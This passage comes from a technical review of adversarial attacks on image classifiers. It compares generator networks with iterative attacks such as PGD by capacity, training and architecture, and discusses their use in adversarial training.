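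The comparison attack, PGD, was strong for problems of this size. For each input, it took 50 steps of size 0.01 from each of ten starting points and kept the best result. Haldar and Song also trained a second classifier against PGD attacks and tried each attack on both classifiers.

Under the Euclidean budget, the learned perturbations pointed in nearly the same directions as the gradient. Under the per-coordinate budget, they pointed along the diagonals, as expected if a strong attack pushes both coordinates to their limits. The jointly trained classifier's test losses under the learned attack, PGD and FGSM approached those of the PGD-trained classifier under the same attacks.

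However, the generator did not always match PGD. It caused fewer misclassifications than PGD on circles and streaks, and a comparable number on moons. On streaks, PGD was noticeably stronger than FGSM against the PGD-trained classifier, and the learned attack was close to FGSM in strength.

Lack of capacity is not the most likely cause. The layer sizes imply that the generator had about 5,250 shared parameters and another 5,900 for each class, for inputs with only two coordinates. Haldar and Song suggest two other reasons. Their PGD stopped perturbing an input as soon as the classifier got it wrong, which favours the number of misclassifications, while the generator was trained only to raise the loss. PGD could also compute a fresh gradient for every test input. Another possible reason is that the generator had to follow a classifier that changed throughout training. Without runs of different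 widths, or longer training against a frozen classifier, the experiment cannot separate these explanations, but it does show that a shortfall can appear even in two dimensions, where the parameter rate is mild.

The regression tests used two small standard data sets, Boston house prices and diabetes progression, with a Euclidean budget and squared-error loss. The models were again trained against the learned attack, and their test losses were competitive with those from PGD-based training. Haldar and Song also say that the learned attack becomes stronger than PGD at larger budgets, but the appendix they cite for this contains no regression results.

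In these regression tests the generator received $x$ but not the target $y$, which can make its attacks much weaker. Suppose that for some $x$, the target is equally likely to lie 1 above or 1 below the model's prediction, and that the attacker can shift the prediction by 0.5 either way. PGD uses the target, so it always shifts the prediction away from it and raises the squared error from 1 to 2.25. A generator without the target shifts the prediction the wrong way half the time, so the squared error averages 1.25, the mean of 2.25 and 0.25. That increase of 0.25 is a fifth of PGD's, however wide the generator is.

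## A feed-forward network that carries out an iterative attack

The generic approximation rate does not apply to a network that copies the steps of PGD. If the classifier is a ReLU network with frozen weights, a feed-forward network can contain a copy of those weights and carry out successive PGD steps in its layers.

### Why one step misses the gate

A classifier with two inputs is small enough to attack by hand. Suppose the attacker wants to raise

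$$f(x_1,x_2)=\mathrm{relu}(x_1+x_2)-2\,\mathrm{relu}(x_1-x_2),$$

where relu($z$) is $z$ if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The input is (0.3, 0.25) and the budget is 0.2, so $x_1$ may range from 0.1 to 0.5 and $x_2$ from 0.05 to 0.45. The starting value of $f$ is 0.55 − 0.10 = 0.45.

Each ReLU acts as a gate that is on, and contributes to the gradient, only when its argument is positive. The first gate contributes (1, 1) and the second contributes −2 times (1, −1), which is (−2, 2). Both are on at the start, so the gradient is (−1, 3). FGSM therefore lowers $x_1$ and raises $x_2$, each by the full 0.2, and ends at (0.1, 0.45), where $f$ is 0.55.

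Only the first eighth of that move helps. Once each input has moved by 0.025, $x_1-x_2$ reaches zero and the second gate switches off. After that, $f$ is $x_1+x_2$, which doesn't change because $x_1$ falls as fast as $x_2$ rises. The attacker should now raise $x_1$, but FGSM keeps lowering it because it computed its gradient before the gate switched off.

PGD with steps of 0.1 recomputes the gradient and turns round:

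| Point | $x_1-x_2$ | Second gate | Gradient | $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start: (0.30, 0.25) | 0.05 | on | (−1, 3) | 0.45 |
| Step 1: (0.20, 0.35) | −0.15 | off | (1, 1) | 0.55 |
| Step 2: (0.30, 0.45) | −0.15 | off | (1, 1) | 0.75 |
| Step 3: (0.40, 0.45) | −0.05 | off | (1, 1) | 0.85 |

The third step would have taken $x_2$ to 0.55, but the projection clips it to 0.45. Within the budget, $f$ never exceeds $2x_2$, whether the second gate is on or off, so its maximum is 0.90, at (0.45, 0.45). Further steps of 0.1 alternate between $x_1=0.4$ and $x_1=0.5$, on either side of the maximum, and $f$ is 0.85 at both. Halving the step size, as APGD does when progress slows, would reach the maximum exactly.

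### Building the steps from ReLUs

To imitate PGD, a network has to compute the gates, the gradient, its signs and the projection. It starts each step by copying the classifier's forward pass, which is already made of ReLUs. If $a_{k-1}$ is the output of layer $k-1$, the next layer computes $z_k=W_ka_{k-1}+b_k$ and $a_k=\mathrm{relu}(z_k)$. The gate $g$ of a neuron should be 1 if its $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. ReLUs cannot produce a sudden jump, but two of them make a steep ramp:

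$$g=\mathrm{relu}(z/\tau)-\mathrm{relu}(z/\tau-1).$$

This is 0 for $z\le 0$, 1 for $z\ge\tau$, and in between only in the narrow interval from 0 to $\tau$.

The backward pass starts from the loss and runs through the layers in reverse. If $v_k$ is the gradient with respect to the outputs of layer $k$, then

$$v_{k-1}=W_k^{\top}(g_k\odot v_k),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the entries one by one. In the two-input example, the gates only multiply the constants 1 and −2, which takes nothing more than a weighted sum. In a deeper classifier, they multiply numbers that themselves depend on the image, and a ReLU layer has no operation for multiplying two variables. But one factor here is always 0 or 1, and the other has some upper limit $B$ on its size, which follows from the classifier's weights. That is enough:

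$$g\,v=\mathrm{relu}\big(v-B(1-g)\big)-\mathrm{relu}\big(-v-B(1-g)\big).$$

With $v=0.7$ and $B=10$, the formula gives relu(0.7) − relu(−0.7) = 0.7 when the gate is on. When the gate is off, it subtracts 10 inside both ReLUs, so both are 0 and the output is 0.

The backward pass ends with one number $u$ per pixel. Another ramp, $\mathrm{relu}(u/\tau+1)-\mathrm{relu}(u/\tau-1)-1$, gives the sign of $u$ unless $u$ lies between $-\tau$ and $\tau$. The network multiplies the signs by the step size, adds them to the current image and clips each pixel $t$ to the interval from $l=x-\varepsilon$ to $h=x+\varepsilon$ by computing $l+\mathrm{relu}(t-l)-\mathrm{relu}(t-h)$. It carries the original $x$ along to compute $l$ and $h$. Repeating the block $T$ times gives $T$ steps of PGD.

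The start of the backward pass depends on the loss. If the attacker raises the score of a chosen wrong class relative to the true one, the starting vector has +1 for the wrong class, −1 for the true class and zeros elsewhere. Cross-entropy requires exponentials, which a small extra network has to approximate, but that network needs only ten inputs for ten classes. The attack network also needs the true label. If it does not receive one, it can use the class that its copy of the classifier predicts for the original image, which is the true label for every image the classifier gets right.

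*Quantifying The Limits of AI Reasoning* (Kratsios, Zvigelsky and Hart, 2025) proves a general version of this. It writes a computation as a circuit of elementary operations and replaces each operation with a small ReLU network. The resulting network computes the same function, and its neuron count grows with the number of operations.

### Errors from the ramps

The imitation is exact as long as no value falls inside a ramp. For any finite set of images, the PGD runs contain a smallest positive $z$ and a smallest non-zero $|u|$. If $\tau$ is below both, the network computes every gate and sign correctly and reproduces PGD on those images. Over a continuous range of inputs, exact imitation is impossible because PGD's end point can jump, which a continuous network can't reproduce. The errors occur at inputs where some neuron is barely on or some gradient component is barely non-zero.

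Steeper ramps make these inputs rarer. A lemma in *Factor Augmented Sparse Throughput Deep ReLU Neural Networks for High Dimensional Regression* (2022) builds a staircase function from ReLUs that is exact except in gaps of width $\Delta$. Narrowing the gaps leaves the network's width and depth unchanged but raises the bound on its weights, $4/\Delta^2$. The gaps can disappear on a digital computer, because numbers there lie on a grid and a ramp that rises between two neighbouring grid values outputs only 0 or 1. Kratsios and colleagues use this to make their imitation exact, with weights stored slightly more precisely than the inputs.

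An early error can grow over later steps. *Transformers as Statisticians* (2023), which builds gradient descent into the layers of a transformer, finds that errors in individual steps add up linearly on convex problems but can grow exponentially with the number of steps on non-convex ones. Attacking a neural network is a non-convex problem. However, these errors don't always weaken the attack. With $\tau=0.1$ in the two-input example, the second gate starts at 0.5 instead of 1, and the computed gradient is (0, 2) instead of (−1, 3). The first step then leaves $x_1$ unchanged and reaches 0.65, and the second reaches 0.85, one step earlier than exact PGD.

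### How large the network has to be

Let $M$ be the number of parameters in the classifier. Each step of the attack uses the classifier's weights once in the forward pass and once, transposed, in the backward pass. The ramps and clips add a few units per neuron or pixel, with weights that are the same everywhere. So a network that carries out $T$ steps needs about $2TM$ parameters if it may contain linear layers, and a small multiple of that if a ReLU has to follow every layer.

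ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image classifier, has about 11.2 million parameters in its usual CIFAR-10 version. A network that carries out 20 PGD steps against it would need roughly 450 million if each forward and backward pass had its own copy of the weights. But every step uses the same weights, so a network that applies one block 20 times has to store only 22 million, or 11 million if the backward pass reuses the forward weights. In theory, this weight sharing is no obstacle. *Looped ReLU MLPs May Be All You Need as Practical Programmable Computers* (2024) shows that a 23-layer ReLU network, applied repeatedly to its own output, can emulate a programmable computer, and *Recurrent neural networks approximate continuous functions* (2026) simulates the iterations of a computing machine with repeated passes through a ReLU network of depth four.

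A common image generator design, also used for attacks, shrinks the image, passes it through six to nine residual blocks and enlarges it again. Each block has two 3×3 convolutions with 256 channels, or about 1.2 million parameters, and the whole generator has 8 to 11 million. The unrolled attack is 40 to 60 times as large without weight sharing, but full sharing makes it no larger than the nine-block generator.

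The generic rate applies to networks that, unlike convolutional ones, do not reuse one filter across the whole image. Without that reuse, ResNet-18 would have about 0.56 billion weights and the network for the 20-step attack about 22 billion. The attack network's size grows only in proportion to the number of steps, whereas the generic rate is exponential in the intrinsic dimension of the data. Kratsios and colleagues also give a construction for arbitrary functions, which puts a separate spike at every possible input. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values with 256 levels each, so this would take $256^{3072}$ spikes, or about $10^{7398}$.

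The same kind of growth appears in a harder task, in which one network imitates the training of another. Wu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Deep Learning via Transformer Models*, construct a transformer with $(2N+4)L$ layers that simulates $L$ gradient steps on an $N$-layer ReLU network. Panigrahi, Malladi and colleagues (2023), in *Trainable Transformer in Transformer*, use approximate gradients to simulate fine-tuning a 125-million-parameter language model in a single forward pass of a transformer with fewer than 2 billion parameters. They note that the straightforward method would be to store the inner model's weights in the outer model's weights, but then they couldn't change during the pass. An attack doesn't need to change the classifier's weights, so a network that simulates one can use this method.

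However, the unrolled network saves no time, because it makes the same 20 forward and 20 backward passes as PGD.

### Redundancy between attack iterations

A feed-forward network that imitates an iterative attack might need less computation if it skipped calculations whose results barely change from one step to the next. Hou, Gao and Liu (2025), in *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget*, measured these changes while attacking ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. On a normally trained classifier, the first step changed the activations by between 1 and 47 per cent, depending on the layer. By the fifth step, no layer changed by more than 10 per cent. On an adversarially trained classifier, every layer changed by less than 1 per cent by the fifth step.

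The gradients are less redundant. Hou and colleagues describe them as converging quickly too, but in the second half of the normally trained classifier, the gradient was still changing by 45 to 74 per cent at the last step they report. The adversarially trained classifier was steadier, at 16 to 20 per cent. At the first layer, the change fell to between 1 and 3 per cent on the normal classifier and below 1 per cent on the robust one. Even these low figures may make a shortcut look more promising than it is, because they mostly reflect the largest gradient components. PGD uses only the sign of each component, so a tiny component that changes sign moves its pixel as far as a large one.

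Their attack, Spiking-PGD, reuses a layer's previous output whenever its input has changed by less than a threshold. With equal computation, it left fewer images correctly classified than PGD and two other iterative attacks on three image data sets, and its advantage was largest when computation was low. When they used it for adversarial training with a threshold of 2.5 per cent, it carried out 45 per cent of the full-precision operations, and the trained classifier's accuracy under attack was 48.78 per cent, against 48.75 per cent with ordinary PGD. In the abstract, they claim comparable results with 30 per cent of the computation, but the nearest setting in the detailed results, at 28 per cent, gave an accuracy of only 43.66 per cent.

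These savings carry over only partly to an unrolled network. Spiking-PGD skips different layers for different images, but a fixed network must contain every layer that some image may need. Spiking-PGD also sends the gradient back through all the layers. If a fixed schedule could cut the forward passes to 45 per cent of their size and left the backward passes unchanged, the 450 million parameters would fall to about 320 million. A much smaller network that imitated the attack would have to predict how the gradients change, and the measurements suggest that this would be easier for adversarially trained classifiers than for ordinary ones.

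### AdvGNN, an attacker built around the classifier

Jaeckle and Kumar (2021), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Graph Neural Networks*, argue that earlier generators fall short of iterative attacks because their architectures ignore the iterative structure of the search. They kept the iterations and trained a graph neural network, AdvGNN, to choose each step. AdvGNN passes information along the edges of a graph that represents the classifier, with one node per neuron and the classifier's weights on the edges.

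Each input node receives the current pixel value, the sign of its current gradient, the pixel's permitted range and the solution of an easier, relaxed version of the attack problem. Every other node receives bounds on its neuron's possible values and a number from the same relaxation. A small network turns each node's data into 32 numbers. AdvGNN then passes these forwards and backwards through the graph once, using the classifier's weights together with learned ones, and outputs a direction for every pixel. The attacker takes a step of 0.01 in this direction, clips each pixel to its permitted range and runs AdvGNN again from the new point. Training covers 40 such steps at a time and rewards a high loss along the whole path, so AdvGNN can learn steps that raise the loss only later.

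AdvGNN uses the same learned weights for all neurons of the same type. Judging by the layer sizes, it has only about 8,500 of these weights, while the classifier it was trained on has about 106,000 parameters. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Graph Neural Networks* (2021) proves in an appendix that this is enough to reproduce PGD exactly, by setting the weights so that AdvGNN passes the sign of the gradient through unchanged. This is much easier than the unrolled construction because AdvGNN receives the classifier's gradient as an input at every step.

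Jaeckle and Kumar tested AdvGNN on three small, robustly trained CIFAR-10 classifiers. For each image, they searched for the smallest budget at which PGD, with up to 20,000 restarts, could find an adversarial example. Every test problem therefore had a solution, but solutions were rare. The table gives the percentage of problems that each attack failed to solve within 100 seconds. MI-FGSM+ is an iterative gradient-sign attack with momentum and random restarts.

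| Classifier | PGD | MI-FGSM+ | Carlini–Wagner | AdvGNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 83.0 | 27.1 | 95.2 | 9.4 |
| Wide | 75.4 | 20.5 | 93.7 | 18.5 |
| Deep | 80.5 | 47.9 | 97.6 | 43.2 |

AdvGNN was trained on 2,500 images using the Base classifier. It attacked the Wide classifier without further training and the Deep classifier after 15 minutes of fine-tuning.

AdvGNN's large margin over PGD is partly due to how Jaeckle and Kumar chose the problems. Each budget is the smallest at which one of thousands of PGD runs succeeded, so another PGD run at the same budget will usually fail. MI-FGSM+ is the fairer comparison. AdvGNN beats it by a large margin on the classifier it was trained on, but by only two to five percentage points on the other two. The step size of the PGD baseline is also unclear. The main text gives 0.1, which failed on 98 per cent of the validation problems, while the appendix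 recommends 0.01, which failed on 84 per cent. The tests probably used 0.01, since the table reports a PGD failure rate of 83 per cent.

AdvGNN shows that a trained attacker with very few learned weights can beat standard iterative attacks if it receives the classifier's structure and a new gradient at each step. This isn't evidence that a generator could beat them in one pass. Jaeckle and Kumar considered having the network point directly to the best adversarial example, but expected this could require a network too large to be practical.

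### Why training need not find this solution

The unrolled construction proves that some feed-forward network of moderate size can match PGD, but that network is much deeper than the usual generators. One step against ResNet-18 takes 18 layers forwards and 18 backwards, so 20 steps take at least 720 layers. The generator with nine residual blocks has 24 layers, too few for even one such step. A shallower network might match PGD by another method, but the construction does not show that one exists.

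Ordinary training may not find these weights, even in a network with the right depth. It starts from random values and raises the average loss of the attacked images, and no term in that objective explicitly rewards copying the classifier. The steep ramps also make training harder, because their slope is zero outside a narrow interval and almost no gradient passes back through them. Gentler ramps would let more gradient through but make the gates and signs less accurate. The attacker could avoid these problems by copying the classifier's weights in by hand, but the resulting network would just be an implementation of PGD and would take as much computation to run.

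In simpler settings, training can lead to an iterative algorithm. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) studies linear transformers that solve regression problems and identifies critical points of the training loss at which each layer carries out one step of a form of gradient descent. By contrast, one step of an attack on ResNet-18 takes 36 layers that all have to work together.

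## Wider and narrower generators against one CIFAR-10 classifier

The most direct test of how close ordinary training comes to PGD, and how much extra width helps, is in *A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks* (Wang and Yu, 2019). Wang and Yu trained a narrow and a wide version of the same generator against one frozen CIFAR-10 classifier, a slim residual network with 16 to 64 filters per layer and, judging by the layer sizes, about 0.27 million parameters. It classified 91.59 per cent of the test images correctly. The perturbation budget was 8/256 of the brightness range, about 0.031.

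Both generators shrink the image to an 8×8 grid, pass it through six residual blocks, enlarge it again and apply a tanh. The base width, which sets the size of every layer, is 8 filters in the narrow generator and 64 in the wide one. The number of weights in a convolution grows with the square of the width, so the narrow generator has about 114,000 parameters and the wide one about 7.3 million.

Wang and Yu also trained two generators that never receive the image. One turns random noise into a perturbation and has about 7.4 million parameters. The other receives only the true label and has about 0.5 million. Since CIFAR-10 has ten classes, the label generator can output only ten different perturbations, each a fixed pattern of 3,072 numbers.

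Every generator trained for 200,000 steps of stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01. With batches of 64, the size used for the classifiers, that is 256 passes through the training images. PGD took ten steps from one random start, each a quarter of the perturbation budget. The last column of the table shows each attack's drop in accuracy divided by PGD's drop of 90.27 points.

| Attack | Input to the generator | Accuracy under attack (%) | Share of PGD's drop (%) |
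|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | – | 57.31 | 38 |
| Generator | Noise | 45.27 | 51 |
| Generator, 8 filters | Image | 31.07 | 67 |
| Generator | Label | 11.17 | 89 |
| Generator, 64 filters | Image | 6.08 | 95 |
| PGD, ten steps | – | 1.32 | 100 |

Widening the generator, which gave it 64 times as many parameters, cut its shortfall against PGD by 84 per cent, from 29.75 percentage points to 4.76. Ten-step PGD is a weak benchmark by current standards, but that hardly matters here because it left so few images correctly classified. Even against a perfect attack that left none, the wide generator would achieve 93 per cent of the attack's effect. The remaining shortfall looks larger when measured by the number of images still classified correctly, which is 4.6 times as high for the wide generator as for PGD.

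### Ten fixed patterns beat the narrow generator

The label generator left 11.17 per cent of images correctly classified, 20 percentage points fewer than the narrow generator, although it took no image as input. Its ten patterns contain 30,720 numbers in total, about a quarter of the narrow generator's parameter count, so size alone does not explain the narrow generator's weakness.

Part of the explanation may be how the narrow generator uses its parameters. It is fully convolutional, so it applies the same small filters everywhere in the image. It has no separate weight for each output pixel and therefore can't simply store a full-size pattern. The label generator begins with a layer that has separate weights for each position in the 8×8 grid, so it can produce a different shape in each corner. The two generators thus differ in architecture as well as in input.

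A network can also come close to the label generator's result without receiving the label. It could contain a copy of the classifier, use it to predict the image's class, and output the stored pattern for that class. This takes about 0.3 million parameters, a twenty-fourth as many as the wide generator has. On images that the classifier gets right, the network would output the same perturbation as the label generator, so these images would contribute at most 11.17 percentage points to accuracy under attack. The classifier gets the other 8.41 per cent of test images wrong without an attack, and in the worst case the perturbations would correct all of them. Accuracy under attack would therefore be at most 19.58 per cent, well below the narrow generator's 31.07. But the narrow generator has less than half the parameters that this design needs, so the comparison doesn't prove that the narrow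 generator could do better with different weights.

The noise generator gives a clearer sign of poor training. Its input carries no information about the image, so even the best noise generator can't be stronger than the best single pattern. Accuracy under a random mixture of patterns is the average of the accuracies under each one, and at least one pattern must bring accuracy down to that average or below. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations*, optimised a single pattern directly against a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 at a budget of 8/255, and the classifier then labelled only 20.9 per cent of images correctly. They attacked a different classifier, with a clean accuracy of 94.9 per cent, so the results are not strictly comparable. Still, 3,072 directly optimised numbers reduced accuracy far more than a generator with 7.4 million parameters,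 which suggests a large optimisation error.

Benz and colleagues also found why knowing the label helps an attack that doesn't use the image. Their single pattern lowered accuracy on every CIFAR-10 class except birds. A plausible reason is that the pattern contains bird features, which push other images towards "bird" but don't change how actual birds are classified. Birds make up a tenth of the test set, so they could account for almost half of the images still classified correctly. When they optimised a separate pattern for each true class, accuracy fell to around 10 per cent or less in every class, in line with the results of Wang and Yu's label generator.

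They note that nobody could use these patterns in a real attack, because the attacker doesn't know the true class of a new image. This matters less if the attacker has the classifier, because they can use its prediction for the unaltered image as the label.

The image is useful even when the label is known. The wide generator, which didn't receive the label, left about half as many images correctly classified as the label generator did. In *UPSET and ANGRI*, Sarkar, Mahbub and colleagues (2017) compared a generator that receives only the target class with one that also receives the image. On MNIST, the generator with the image needed smaller perturbations whenever the success rate was above about 60 per cent, and its advantage grew against a classifier trained on noisy, rotated and shifted digits. As the penalty on large perturbations rose, the generator without the image stopped producing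 perturbations towards the digits 0 and 1, which were the hardest targets, and concentrated on the others.

In these experiments the label is the attacker's target, so they measure how much the image helps the generator, not how much the true label does. Baluja and Fischer came closer to testing the true label on MNIST. They also gave their generators the activations of the classifier's last hidden layer, from which one more layer computes the predicted class. This made little difference. Across three architectures and three distance penalties, the success rate changed by between −2.7 and +6.3 points, with no consistent gain for two of the three architectures. But digits are easy to recognise, and an attack towards a fixed wrong class depends less on the true class than an attack that may end in any wrong class. Neither Baluja and Fischer nor Wang and Yu trained two CIFAR-10 generators of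 equal size that both received the image and differed only in whether they received the label.

### What two widths leave open

Wang and Yu report accuracy only on test images, so the cause of the narrow generator's weakness is uncertain. Poor generalisation is unlikely, because the wide generator has 64 times as many parameters for memorising the training images, yet it is 25 points stronger on test images. The narrow generator is therefore probably underfitting. This could be because no setting of its 114,000 parameters gives a stronger attack, or because 200,000 training steps did not find one.

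Both generators used the same learning rate, and a rate that suits 64 filters may not suit 8. Extra width can also make training easier, so the wide generator's success does not show whether the narrow one had too little capacity or was just harder to train. Testing intermediate widths would show only whether the improvement is gradual.

The generators were also trained to raise average cross-entropy rather than to lower accuracy. If the narrow generator used a larger share of its capacity than the wide one on images that already fooled the classifier, comparing accuracy would make it look further behind than it is on cross-entropy.

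### Generators against classifiers trained to resist them

The wide generator's success did not carry over to a more robust classifier. In an appendix, Wang and Yu trained the same four kinds of generator against two classifiers of the same architecture, one trained on images attacked by PGD and the other trained jointly with a generator, each network updating against the other. The table gives the accuracy under each attack and, in brackets, the drop in accuracy as a share of the drop PGD caused.

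| Attack | PGD-trained classifier (%) | Jointly trained classifier (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.30 | 91.08 |
| Generator, noise | 74.13 (3) | 85.91 (11) |
| Generator, image, 8 filters | 72.74 (7) | 74.66 (35) |
| Generator, label | 70.15 (15) | 81.46 (21) |
| Generator, image, 64 filters | 71.26 (12) | 53.68 (80) |
| FGSM | 47.63 (81) | 72.81 (39) |
| PGD | 41.16 (100) | 44.28 (100) |

Against the PGD-trained classifier, the wide generator achieved only 12 per cent of PGD's drop in accuracy, compared with 95 per cent against the undefended classifier. The extra width added only 1.5 points. Wang and Yu say this is because the PGD-trained classifier is so robust that a generator can't learn much from it. But PGD lowered that classifier's accuracy by 34 points and a single FGSM step lowered it by almost 28, so much larger drops were possible.

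Most of this damage seems to require a different perturbation for each image. Benz and colleagues optimised a single pattern against a PGD-trained ResNet-18, and accuracy fell only from 83.8 to 82.6 per cent. The noise generator's drop of 1.2 points is therefore about what we should expect even with good training. But on the undefended classifier, direct optimisation suggests that a single pattern could have lowered accuracy much further.

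Unlike the noise generator, the wide generator receives the image, so lack of access to the image can't explain its shortfall. Its parameter count isn't the obvious limit either. A network that received the label and computed one FGSM step through copies of the classifier's weights would need about 0.54 million parameters, a thirteenth of the wide generator's number, but roughly twice its 18 layers. The remaining possible causes are too little depth, the missing label and poor training. The label generator's small lead over the wide generator, 1.1 points, is consistent with either the missing label or poor training, although a gap of this size could also come from chance differences between training runs.

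On the jointly trained classifier, by contrast, widening the generator raised the drop it caused from 35 to 80 per cent of PGD's, and the label generator was weaker than both generators that received the image. So the benefit of width depends heavily on the classifier under attack, and a result on an undefended classifier is weak evidence about a defended one.

The appendix also covers classifiers with ten times as many filters per layer. These were more accurate without an attack, but ten-step PGD still reduced the undefended version's accuracy from 94.69 to 1.08 per cent. Wang and Yu did not train generators against frozen versions of these wide classifiers, so their experiments don't show whether a generator has to grow with the classifier it attacks.

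### Width matters less in joint training

Wang and Yu built their generator mainly to help train robust classifiers. They trained the two networks together, the classifier to minimize the sum of its losses on clean and attacked images and the generator to maximize the loss on the attacked ones. When both networks updated at the same rate, the classifier tended to overpower the generator. Training could then settle at a point where no small change seemed to improve the generator, but they found that "just running more gradient steps" made it stronger.

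This is direct evidence of optimisation error, since the attack improved while the architecture stayed the same. To reduce this error, they gave the generator five gradient steps on each batch for every step of the classifier. On MNIST they used five batches of five steps each, because the extra training made the classifier more robust. They also added a penalty to the classifier's objective that discourages updates after which the generator's gradient becomes large, to stop the two networks from oscillating.

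Generator width made almost no difference to the PGD accuracy of jointly trained classifiers, which was 33.56 per cent with the 8-filter generator and 33.38 per cent with the 64-filter generator. Classifiers trained with the noise and label generators reached 35.16 and 37.70 per cent. Wang and Yu found this slightly surprising because the same generators differ so much in strength against a frozen classifier, and suggested that the generators' similar output layers might be the reason.

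Other aspects of the training mattered more. The jointly trained classifier in the main experiment, whose generator had the same 64-filter design, kept 44.28 per cent accuracy under PGD. This was almost 11 points higher than in the comparison of generators, a gap more than twice the spread between the four kinds of generator. Wang and Yu do not explain the gap, but they conclude that step sizes and the number of steps for each network affect the result more than the architecture does.

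A classifier's robustness after joint training is a poor measure of what the generator can represent. A wide generator may be much stronger than a narrow one after 200,000 steps against a frozen classifier, yet be no better for training a classifier that changes every few steps.

### Architectures from 3 to 234 million parameters

Two years earlier, Baluja and Fischer had compared generators of different designs, but they did not include an iterative attack as a baseline. On MNIST they tried a fully connected network and two convolutional ones, each trained to make the classifier output a chosen wrong digit. With the heaviest penalty on distance from the original image, the three succeeded on 69.1, 61.8 and 66.6 per cent of images. With a penalty a tenth as large, the rates were 95.9, 89.2 and 91.4 per cent. Reducing the penalty raised success by about 25 to 27 points, whereas the architectures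 differed by at most about 7 points at either penalty.

On ImageNet, Baluja and Fischer attacked the classifier Inception-ResNet-v2 with generators that differed much more in size. Some generators produced a complete altered image, and others produced only a perturbation to add to the original. They trained a separate generator for each of four target classes: binoculars, soccer ball, volcano and zebra.

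| Generator | Parameters (millions) | Output | Average success (%) | Range over targets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-Deconv | 3.4 | Image | 87.9 | 83.0–92.1 |
| Resize-Conv | 3.8 | Image | 75.6 | 61.4–91.1 |
| Conv-Deconv | 12.8 | Image | 74.5 | 56.6–87.3 |
| Base-Deconv | 3.4 | Perturbation | 41.5 | 0.2–66.0 |
| Conv-FC | 233.7 | Perturbation | 61.1 | 0.0–85.6 |

Among the generators that output an image, the smallest did best. It had an advantage because its first layers were copied from the classifier, including their trained weights. When both output perturbations, the largest generator beat the smallest, but it failed completely when the target class was "volcano". The smaller generators that output an image reached 87 to 91 per cent on that target, so it was not unusually hard for this classifier.

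A lack of parameters can hardly explain that failure. More than half of the 233.7 million are in the final layer, which has separate weights for each of the 268,203 output values. The generators that output perturbations had nonetheless learned to ignore most of the input. One of them added nearly the same ghostly soccer ball to every photograph, so it made almost no use of the capacity that distinguishes a generator from a single stored perturbation.

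Short training is a likely cause. Each generator saw about 128,000 images, a tenth of one pass through ImageNet. Baluja and Fischer also chose one set of training parameters for all the architectures, after trial runs on the volcano class that were a quarter as long. Without a fixed perturbation budget, the generators could also differ in how much distortion they used to succeed. The comparison therefore can't measure the effect of size, though it shows that a large generator can train badly.

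### Recent tests of size

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated Wang and Yu's comparison, which tested several widths of one generator against a fixed image classifier and used a white-box attack as the benchmark. *GENADA*, for example, compares families of architectures but not different sizes within a family. The closest recent experiment is on vision-language models, which describe images or answer questions about them. In *Beyond Random Starts* (November 2026), Shahgir, Khan and colleagues trained a generator called SPARK to alter an image so that three frozen image encoders would see it as similar to another image. They then tested the altered images on six vision-language models not used in training. An attack counted as a success if the model's description of the altered image matched its description of the other image.

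Doubling the generator's channels increased its size from 9.8 to 35.5 million parameters but raised its success rate only from 42.2 to 43.7 per cent. An iterative attack with 300 steps reached 61.6 per cent. Running the smaller generator four times, with each pass refining the previous perturbation, achieved 53.4 per cent with almost the same computation as one pass of the wider generator. On image classes absent from the training data, the wider generator's success rate was only 0.2 points higher than the smaller one's, and on a different image collection it was 0.5 points lower.

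The type of layer affected success more than the width did. Removing the small generator's Transformer block, which combines information from distant parts of the image, cut 3.4 million parameters, a third of the total, and lowered success from 42.2 to 31.2 per cent. Widening the generator had added 25.7 million parameters and raised success by only 1.5 points.

These success rates don't measure the white-box shortfall, and they can fall even when a generator gets better at fooling the encoders it trained against. In another of SPARK's comparisons, Shahgir and colleagues replaced the four passes of one network with four separate networks, which raised the total to 39.1 million parameters. The larger generator reached a lower loss on both training and validation images, so it was better at fooling those encoders, but its success on the unseen models fell from 53.4 to 50.8 per cent. The wider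 single-pass generator may likewise have improved more against the encoders than its 1.5-point gain suggests, but Shahgir and colleagues don't report its training or validation loss.

Warnecke and Rieck (2026), in *Almost for Free*, tested the opposite extreme, a generator made of one 3×3 filter per colour channel, with 27 weights in total. Trained on only 100 images, it had a success rate of 56 per cent against the ImageNet classifier VGG-13, compared with 27 per cent for a standard edge-detection filter. The average distortion was about three times what the usual budget of 8/255 allows, so these rates are weak evidence of performance within that budget.

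Larger 5×5 filters, with 75 weights, were clearly more successful, especially when there were few training images, so capacity seems to limit the attack at this scale. More training images also helped, but Warnecke and Rieck trained every filter for 25 passes through its training set, so a filter with 3,000 images also received 30 times as much training as one with 100. The improvement may therefore not come from lower generalisation error.

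## The same attack solved image by image and by a shared generator

A comparison between a generator and PGD usually changes several things at once: the two attacks search differently, they often have different information, and the generator has to use one network for every image. Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, came closer to isolating the effect of sharing one network. They optimised one type of attack separately for each CIFAR-10 image, then trained a generator to produce the same type of attack with the same objective.

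Dong and colleagues wanted to make a classifier more robust. Adversarial training usually uses one PGD perturbation per image, and the classifier may then resist PGD but remain vulnerable to other attacks. They therefore trained on a distribution of perturbations around each image, hoping to cover the perturbations that other attacks might find.

### Three ways to produce the distribution

The attacker that works image by image is called EXP, because its distribution has an explicit formula. For image $i$, each input value receives the perturbation

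$$\delta=\varepsilon\tanh(\mu_i+\sigma_i r),\qquad r\sim\mathcal N(0,1),$$

with its own mean $\mu_i$, spread $\sigma_i$ and random number $r$. EXP therefore fits 6,144 numbers per CIFAR-10 image, two for each input value. With $\mu=1$ and $\sigma=0.5$, for example, about two-thirds of the draws lie between 46 and 91 per cent of the budget. EXP chooses the means and spreads to solve

$$\max_{\mu_i,\sigma_i}\;\mathbb E\big[L(f(x_i+\delta),y_i)\big]+\lambda H(\delta).$$

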